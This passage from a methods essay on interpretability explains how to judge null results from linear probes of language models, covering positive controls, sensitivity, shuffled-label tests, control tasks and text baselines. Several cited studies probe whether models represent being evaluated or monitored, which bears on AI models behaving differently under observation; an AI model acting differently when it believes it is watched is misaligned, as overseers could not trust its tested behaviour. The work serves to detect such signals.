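In the control, the same pipeline separated conversations that contained an objection from those that didn't, scoring 1.000 on all eight models. The paper concludes that each failure is "an absence rather than an artifact", except for the 0.5B result, which it calls underpowered.

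The control is too easy to support that conclusion, because a conversation with an objection contains an extra message, which makes the two classes visibly different in their text. Like an easy reproduction target, the control can also pass despite a serious fault. A fault that halves the signal could leave the control at 1.000 but lower the 7B model's result from 0.778 to 0.65, which fails.

The small number of questions is a second problem. By the formula for small training sets, a difference-in-means direction fitted on 66 questions with 2,048 coordinates would score 0.617 if the best direction scored about 0.90. That calculation again assumes equal noise in every direction and probably overstates the loss, but the control can't show by how much. Aamir and Bin Adil raise the same possibility for the 14B model, which had only 61 usable questions and scored lower than the 7B model. The problem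 could also affect the 1.5B and 3B models, which had 61 and 66. The number of questions doesn't explain the differences among the Llama models, which all had 84.

Even there, the distinction between pass and fail is less certain than it looks. If there were one example of each outcome per question, the scores of the 3B and 8B Llama models would each have a standard error of about 0.04. The gap of 0.055 between them would then be about one standard error of the difference.

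Four of the five failing directions also beat their shuffled-label thresholds, so they are not nulls in the usual sense. Aamir and Bin Adil say this, and describe a weak signal that becomes usable only in larger models. The small models lack a direction that reaches 0.70 with this much data. Even the weak signal is doubtful for Llama 3.2 1B. It beat the threshold by 0.010, and a threshold estimated from 20 shuffles is uncertain by about that much. The reported score also comes from the best layer, which biases it upward.

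The kind of objection may also have helped the probe. Each kind appeared only once per question, so a switch and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection, and the probe could partly detect which kind it was. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil fitted separate directions within each kind. These were broadly similar, with all 46 cosines positive, so the probe's direction probably doesn't just detect the kind of objection.

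They next removed the direction from the model's activations to see whether the model gave in less often. The confidence intervals for this experiment show which effect sizes each null result can rule out.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Change in the rate of switching (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
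| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

They interpret the first row as showing no effect and conclude that a direction's probe score predicts whether removing that direction matters. The Llama interval excludes an effect as large as −4.8, but the interval for Qwen2.5 1.5B includes it, so that experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the 7B model's.

A threshold that is too high can also produce a null. In one experiment on individual attention heads, the best head in the 7B model scored 0.840, above the 0.821 threshold that corrects for testing all 784 heads. But each head also had to beat the mean plus two standard deviations of its own shuffled scores. For this head that was 0.924, so the result was recorded as a failure. A few extreme shuffled scores had inflated the standard deviation. Using the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores instead avoids this problem.

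They could run a better control with the data they already had, by refitting the 7B direction on random subsets of 61, 40 and 17 questions and counting how often it still passes. If a signal that strong often fails with 61 questions, the 1.5B model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the signal.

### A null that failed its own control

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) handled a similar situation differently. It tested whether a model that picks one of two routes has also represented where the other route leads. Each prompt described a small graph as a list of rules, with two first moves, A and B, and rewards at the end. Gemma 4 31B had to answer A or B. A probe had to use the activation just before the answer to pick, from six names, the second state on the route not taken.

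Sion first checked that the model could do the task. The model got 60 of 60 two-step graphs right and 48 of 60 four-step ones. Sion had dropped an earlier candidate, Qwen3 4B, which got 56% of two-step graphs right, barely better than a coin flip.

The test used pairs of graphs with the same best move but a different unchosen route, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both graphs. Guessing would get 1 pair in 36 right (2.8%). The probe scored 2.0% on 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, scored 19.5%. The result failed the criterion Sion had set in advance.

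In the follow-up, Sion checked whether the probe itself had failed by testing the same kind of probe on an easier task, identifying the first state on the chosen route, which the prompt states outright. It scored near chance. Ordinary linear probes on the same activations read the model's choice with 97 to 100% accuracy, so the activations contained this information. The first kind of probe failed because it represented the six names by their fixed token embeddings. The names were arbitrary, so those embeddings contain no information about a name's place in the graph. The 0.020 result was therefore almost no evidence about the model.

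Sion then built a new task in which the chosen route stays the same within a pair and only the continuation of the unchosen route changes. The probe now had two options, so chance was 0.5. This time Sion included controls with thresholds set beforehand. One control required identifying the first state on the chosen route from twelve candidates with at least 80% accuracy.

| Run | First state on the chosen route | Continuation of the chosen route | Continuation of the unchosen route |
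|---|---|---|---|
| First, layer 56 | 0.399 | | 0.479 (p = 0.75) |
| Second, layer 40, more data | 0.886 | 0.756 | 0.521 (p = 0.18) |

Because the control failed in the first run, Sion recorded 0.479 as inconclusive instead of as a null. The control failed partly because the code had chosen a poor layer. It chose layer 56 by its score on the unchosen route, but those scores were all close to chance, so the choice was nearly random. At layer 40 the control reached 0.752, and its score was still rising with the amount of training data. For the second run, Sion collected more data and chose the layer by the control's score on separate graphs. Any experimenter who might get a null can do the same, because scores for a signal that may not exist are a poor basis for choosing a layer.

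The second null result is much more informative. Its 95% interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, which implies a standard error of about 0.02 and a smallest reliably detectable accuracy of about 0.555. A signal as strong as the one for the chosen route would have shown up clearly. The comparison is imperfect, because in many of the chosen-route examples the activations of the candidate names could also reveal the answer. Where they couldn't, accuracy was still 0.712, but that figure comes from only 26 groups of graphs that Sion selected after seeing the results.

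A small signal remains possible. Sion considered a final test on 600 new groups and calculated that the test would have a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02, the size seen so far. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly three times as many groups. Sion decided not to run the test and reports the signal as not detected.

### Sensitivity measured layer by layer

Passing a control at one layer doesn't show that the pipeline would pass it at another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested features found by sparse autoencoders by removing them from the model. If a feature seems to stand for some word, removing it should hurt the model's prediction of that word more than its predictions elsewhere. This test intervenes on the model instead of probing it, but a null result still leaves open whether the test could have detected an effect. As a positive control,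 the study removed the direction that most directly raises the word's output score, which should nearly always have the expected effect.

| Model and layer | Control effects detected | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |

Someone who had checked the test only on the smaller model would have trusted it on the larger one, where it missed almost everything at layer 8. The control itself didn't work at that layer, which may explain the misses. The last column shows that removing the direction there usually hurt the prediction of the word less than it hurt other predictions. The test's sensitivity at that layer is therefore unknown, and the 7% doesn't measure how often it misses real effects.

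The study relied on the control only for the 160M model, where the test detected 90% of the control directions' effects overall and confirmed 40% of the autoencoder features. If the test also detects 90% of real feature effects, about 44% of the features have an effect, so missed effects explain little of the gap between 40% and 100%. But real features may have weaker effects than the control directions, and the test would then miss more of them.

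### From a null to a probability

Bayes' rule turns sensitivity into a statement about the model. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the experiment, that the model encodes the property in a form the probe could read. Let $S$ be the sensitivity and $\alpha$ the false alarm rate. After a null, the probability is

$$P(\text{signal} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{\pi(1-S)}{\pi(1-S) + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)} .$$

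Suppose a property is equally likely to be present or absent before the experiment, and the pipeline has a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. After a null result, the probability that the property is present is $0.40/(0.40+0.95) \approx 30\%$. With a sensitivity of 95%, it is $0.05/(0.05+0.95) = 5\%$.

| Sensitivity | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
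| 7% | 20% | 49% | 80% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

If the pipeline's sensitivity is 7%, a null result is almost no evidence against the signal. Even at 60%, someone who had good reason to expect the signal should still think it more likely than not that it exists.

The pipeline detects strong signals more reliably than weak ones, so a null result is better evidence against a strong signal. In the planting example, if the probability that a signal is present starts at 50%, a null result lowers it to under 1% for a signal of strength 0.92, to 20% for one of strength 0.86, and only to 45% for one of strength 0.76.

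The formula uses the sensitivity of the whole pipeline, but a planted signal tests only the steps after the activations are saved to disk. If there is a 10% chance that an earlier fault has completely hidden the signal, a measured sensitivity of 95% falls to about 86%, and the probability that the signal is present despite a null result rises from 5% to 13%. A successful reproduction on the same model lowers that 10% chance, which is why it makes sense to run both checks.

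Null results count as separate evidence only if their errors are independent. Two independent nulls at 60% sensitivity lower the probability that a signal exists from 50% to 15%. If two runs share a wrong token index, neither can detect the signal, so the second adds no evidence.

The false alarm rate needs measuring as well. Sion first assumed that a probe with no information gets both graphs of a pair right a quarter of the time. But the two graphs in a pair have opposite correct answers, so a probe that always gives them opposite answers gets half the pairs right by luck. In a simulation, such probes passed the planned test every time. Sion changed the test before collecting the data, and the simulated false alarm rate fell to about 2%.

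Some researchers already publish these numbers with their null results. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (Zhang and Yao, 2026), a study of models that predict listeners' emotional responses to sound, gives a minimum detectable effect for every null and reports how each test behaves when the true effect is zero. For a probe on the city sentences, the equivalent would be one sentence: the AUROC was 0.53, and the same pipeline detects a planted signal that would give an AUROC of 0.86 in 76% of runs, and one that would give 0.70 in 10%.

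## Repairing a null without producing a false positive

Following the advice so far can produce a false positive. Someone who gets a null and then keeps varying the prompt, token, layer and probe will usually find a high score eventually, even if the model doesn't encode the property.

### How much a search inflates the best score

If a useless probe has a 5% chance of passing the threshold by luck, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent tries passes is $1 - 0.95^N$. The table also gives the typical best score on a test set with 100 examples per class. The best score is the highest after replacing each score $s$ below 0.5 with $1 - s$.

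| Independent tries | Chance that at least one passes | Typical best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.57 |
| 29 | 77% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.61 |
| 2,088 | practically certain | 0.65 |

The last row is what nine templates, eight token positions and 29 layers come to.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tries. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies it to sweeps of up to 49 layers, which lowers the threshold to about 0.001. The weakest of the paper's main scores, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, has a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, so it remains significant after the correction. The correction matters for a score of 0.60 on a small test set.

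Searching over neighbouring layers amounts to fewer independent tries than the number of layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so a sentence that happens to score too high at layer 14 will probably also do so at layer 15. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that from three-eighths of the depth upward, the AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers. This only suggests that the layers share errors, because a real signal can give similar AUROCs at two layers even if their errors are independent. In a reanalysis of a published study of 15 models, Noël treats the search over layers as equivalent to between 4.0 and 44.5 independent tries.

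With a range that wide, it is better to measure the number than to assume it. The experimenter runs the whole search many times on shuffled labels and counts the share $q$ of searches in which at least one score passes the single-try threshold $\alpha$. The search is then worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent tries. If 30% of the shuffled searches over 29 layers pass at the 5% level, the 29 layers count as seven.

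Without such a baseline, a best score is hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports best-layer AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.86 for 20 models, while the averages over all layers are mostly near 0.5. The paper treats a large gap between the two as a sign that the signal is concentrated in a few layers. That may be right, but picking the best of 15 to 47 layers produces a gap even when there is no signal.

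Searching over settings such as the layer makes a false positive more likely, but a null that remains after the search is stronger evidence than a null from a single try, provided the pipeline works. *Knowing When Not to Answer* picks the best layer separately for each new domain and still finds weak transfer to some of them. Picking the best layer can only raise the scores, so it can't have caused the weak transfer.

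### Searching on the old result and testing on the new one

The safest way to repair the pipeline is to tune it on a result that somebody else has already established on the same model. The experimenter can change the token rule, the hook point, the centring and the penalty until the probe matches the published score. This tuning doesn't use the new property's labels, so it can't inflate the new property's score.

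This also makes the final test more sensitive. With 100 test examples per class, a Bonferroni correction for 2,088 tries would raise the significance threshold from an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.67. The true AUROC needed for an 80% chance of detection would rise from 0.61 to about 0.71.

Some choices, especially the template and the layer, don't carry over from one property to another, so the experimenter needs to set aside part of the new data to make them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data, keeping pairs together, and only then scores the separate evaluation sets. The choice of layer therefore can't bias those scores.

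The next step is to freeze the pipeline and write down what will count as a signal. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the real cause of that answer. The code assigned each question to a development, selection or test set by hashing its identity. Eftekharizadeh revised the methods freely on the development set, fixed the remaining choices on the selection set and analysed each test set once. The paper reports all three methods, including two abandoned during development. If a frozen pipeline fails on the test set, a second attempt needs new test data, because replacing each failed method with another is itself a search.

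Keeping to a criterion is hard, even for someone studying this problem. Noël first required 75% agreement for one of his analyses and got 70%. After seeing the numbers, he chose a subset of templates and a new cut-off of 90%, which reversed the verdict. He later dropped the new criterion and described the episode in the paper.

Testing a direction on a second source can show whether its score holds elsewhere, which held-out items from the same source can't. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one direction scored 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.485. More questions from that one benchmark would probably have confirmed the high score.

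### Running the same search on shuffled labels

A shuffled-label test has to repeat every choice that the real experiment made by looking at scores. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this for a scan over 29 layers. It swaps true and false at random within each pair of statements, which turns the labels into noise but leaves the topics balanced. It then reruns the full pipeline and records the best held-out AUROC over the layers. If $A_{\text{obs}}$ is the real best score and $A_b$ the best score in shuffle $b$ of $B$, the p-value is

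$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Taking the maximum across layers within each shuffle accounts for the correlation between layers, so no further correction for the number of layers is needed.

An experimenter who wants to name particular layers has to test each one, and with too few shuffles no layer can reach significance after correction. Yen tested 21 layers with 100 shuffles each, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of 21 p-values by 21, which gives 0.21, so no signal, however strong, could have passed. Reaching 0.05 would have required at least 419 shuffles per layer, and Yen rightly calls the test uninformative.

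### Meaningless directions can score well

Shuffling both the training and test labels shows what happens when activations and labels have no relation, but not whether the relation in the real data has anything to do with the property. To test that, the experimenter shuffles only the training labels and scores the resulting direction on the real test labels.

Such a direction has no meaning, but it need not score 0.5. Suppose the class means in the test set differ by a vector $\delta$, and the activations vary around them with covariance $\Sigma$. Along a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the squared gap between the means averages $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d$ and the variance averages $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The dimension cancels, so the squared signal-to-noise ratio and the AUROC are roughly

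$$D^2 \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

or one minus that if the direction happens to point the other way. When the squared gap is 6% of the total variance, a random direction typically scores about 0.57 or 0.43. More test examples don't bring this closer to 0.5. Noël, who gives this derivation, predicted an average of 0.570 at a single layer for his test set and observed 0.599.

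Taking the best layer raises the figure further, which helps explain why Noël's randomly swapped pairs gave 70% to 116% of the published evaluation-awareness scores. With one version of the prompt, three of the four published scores were more than two standard deviations above this level, but none exceeded it by that much with both versions. When he added refusal as a second property, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and property passed the same test.

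Some results hold up after this kind of correction. Noël also rechecked a study that reports a correlation of 0.600 between evaluation-awareness scores and model size. He subtracted the score that a search over layers would reach by chance, about 30% of the typical published score, and the correlation fell only to 0.561. He could not run the harder test of comparing that study's results against meaningless directions.

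Yen's result was weaker than its best scores suggested. The probe was meant to detect conflicts between the prompt and what the model had memorised. Its best AUROCs across 21 layers were 0.94 and 0.98 on two comparisons, and both passed a permutation test of the maximum. But the scores of 2,000 random directions varied so widely that even probe AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.18 fell within their range. Yen had decided beforehand that the probe must beat random directions in at least half of the layers. It did not, so Yen withdrew the claim that most layers carry a transferable signal.

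Random directions can also be too weak a control. Eftekharizadeh gave models a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, and fitted a direction using the named answer as the label. Changing the activations along this direction had a much larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matched geometry. However, a direction fitted by the same pipeline on scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The scrambled-label control was stricter because it differed from the real direction only in the meaning of the labels.

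### Control tasks

Another way to repair a null is to use a more flexible probe, as with the colour of the discs in Othello, but such a probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

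A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Limiting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, didn't help.

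For the city sentences, an equivalent control would give each country a random label and keep it the same in every sentence. A probe that scores well on this control can memorise countries, and might have done so with the real labels too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to positions. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for early positions. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

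One objection to ranking probes by selectivity is that a probe that is good at extracting information will also do well on the control task. The control assumes that the activations don't help with the random task, but they contain the word's identity, which the probe can use. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a high score, but it doesn't show that the property is absent.

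### What the text alone gives away

A probe can also beat every shuffled control by detecting the format or vocabulary of the prompt. Braun therefore requires both a task with random labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier the experimenter can build from surface differences in the text.

The strength of the text baseline matters. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.816, far above classifiers that used only prompt length (0.584) or the number of special characters (0.598). Noël's classifier, which used word counts, reached 0.993 on the same test set. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to a test, and "write" and "message" to real use. This result shows that any direction related to format could have scored well. It doesn't show that text beats activations, because his classifier was trained on labelled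 examples from this test set and the probe was not.

Word counts miss properties that a reader could infer from the text but that no single word reveals, so another language model can serve as the baseline for those properties. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probed a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would derail its responses, and balanced accuracy was 0.83 to 0.87 over many layers. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on Llama 3.2 1B, which had not generated any of the responses, because ambiguous prompts derail models more often and the small model represents ambiguity too. Only the remaining 14 points or so can reflect information specific to the large model, and part of that gap may come from the large model representing the same prompt more accurately.

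*The Illusion of Intent* trained probes for malicious intent, then removed the most predictive words from the prompts, and the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on vocabulary, but it is not evidence that the models fail to represent intent, because a score below 0.10 means the probes still separated the two classes well, only in reverse order. A probe refitted on the altered prompts might have done well.

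### When the control removes the signal

Controls can also cause false nulls. In an informal audit, a researcher trained a probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored, and got an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting one tag from the system prompt lowered the score to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of text of the same length barely changed it. The researcher concluded that the probe had detected the prompt text rather than the model's belief. But the model needed that tag to infer that it was being monitored. Without it, the model had no reason to believe anything different in the two conditions, so even a perfect probe for the belief would have scored 0.50.

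To separate the two explanations, the experimenter has to vary the wording and the meaning independently. One test prompt could announce the monitoring in ordinary language without the tag, and another could contain the tag but explain that it has no effect. Devbunova's four groups of prompts vary evaluation and format independently in the same way.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, went further and removed format from the activations themselves. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then predicted each activation from its dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, subtracted the prediction, and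 fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, against a chance level of 33.3%. They concluded that format explained the entire separation between the reasoning types.

The subtraction would have given this result whatever the model represents. Each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so predicting an activation from its dataset is the same as predicting it from its class. Subtracting that prediction therefore has the same effect as centring each class on its own mean. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version, without the dataset label, to future work. Their experiment does show that a probe's perfect score is not evidence of separate reasoning modes when each mode has its own dataset.

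A baseline can be too strict in a less obvious way. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that took the same word embeddings as input.

| Activations from | Accuracy, linear probe | Selectivity, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

The second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points, and with a hidden-layer probe it falls 0.1 points behind. But its selectivity is the highest of the three, which suggests that the probe reaches nearly the same accuracy on the two networks in different ways. It can look up the word in the untrained network, but in the second layer it has to rely more on what ELMo computed from context. The small difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech.

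Text baselines have a similar limit. If a classifier using word counts scores 0.993, no probe can do noticeably better, whichever model is being probed. The remedy is to change the test set until the text classifier does badly. Word counts should score near chance on complete pairs of city sentences with held-out cities and balanced countries. For a property such as sentiment, which the words legitimately indicate, negated sentences like those in Leung's second task can be used for the same purpose.

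The general safeguard is to measure both how often a set of controls accepts a real signal and how often it rejects an empty one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* does this for simplified descriptions of simulated physical systems. Two criteria together rejected all 72 empty descriptions and accepted all 24 correct ones. When the method had to estimate the descriptions from data, the number accepted fell to 17 of 24. In a probing experiment, researchers can also run the controls on the planted signals they use to measure the pipeline's sensitivity. If the controls reject most of these signals, the controls may be causing the null.

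### Wording and reporting a null

If a linear probe does not detect truth at the full stop with one template, that does not establish that "truth is not encoded in this model", which is a claim about every position, layer, template and form of representation. Some papers already limit their claims to the experiment they ran. Devbunova writes that she does not claim that evaluation awareness is absent from the model's representations. Eftekharizadeh's rule is that a failed control supports only the words "not established", and only for the pathway tested.

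Readers can judge a null result only if the experimenter reports what they did. The table lists the minimum to report and shows how it applies to the residual probe of Sahoo and colleagues.

| What to report | What Sahoo and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Model, revision and precision | Qwen3-14B in bfloat16; no revision |
| Prompt exactly as the model received it | The template, but no rendered example with role markers |
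| Token rule | Last input token, which depends on the missing rendering |
| Hook point | Layer 32, numbered from 0 to 40; no exact point in the forward pass |
| Centring and scaling | Not stated for the first probe; the residual step removes the class means |
| Sample size and split | 750 questions, 250 per class, five-fold cross-validation |
| Probe and search | Logistic regression with $C = 1$; best of 41 layers by accuracy |
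| Reproduced result on the same model | None |
| Smallest detectable effect | None for the residual probe |

This is more detail than many papers provide, and the code is public, so a reader could probably fill several gaps. The serious gap is in the last row. Planting a difference between the three classes would have shown the problem at once, because the residual step would have removed the planted difference too.

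Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether adding the difference between two class means to the activations changed the model's reasoning more than adding random vectors did. It corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, against 31.7% for random vectors (p = 0.286). The test used at most 15 questions and 20 random vectors, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and its result needs the same cautious wording.

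Their paper states that no reasoning-specific geometry remains once format is gone. A wording that fits the evidence would be: "A linear probe at the last input token of layer 32 in Qwen3-14B separated three datasets perfectly. Because each type of reasoning came from one dataset, this experiment could not distinguish differences between types of reasoning from differences between datasets." For an ordinary null, where the pipeline could have found the signal, the wording would instead end with the reproduced score and the smallest effect the pipeline reliably detects.
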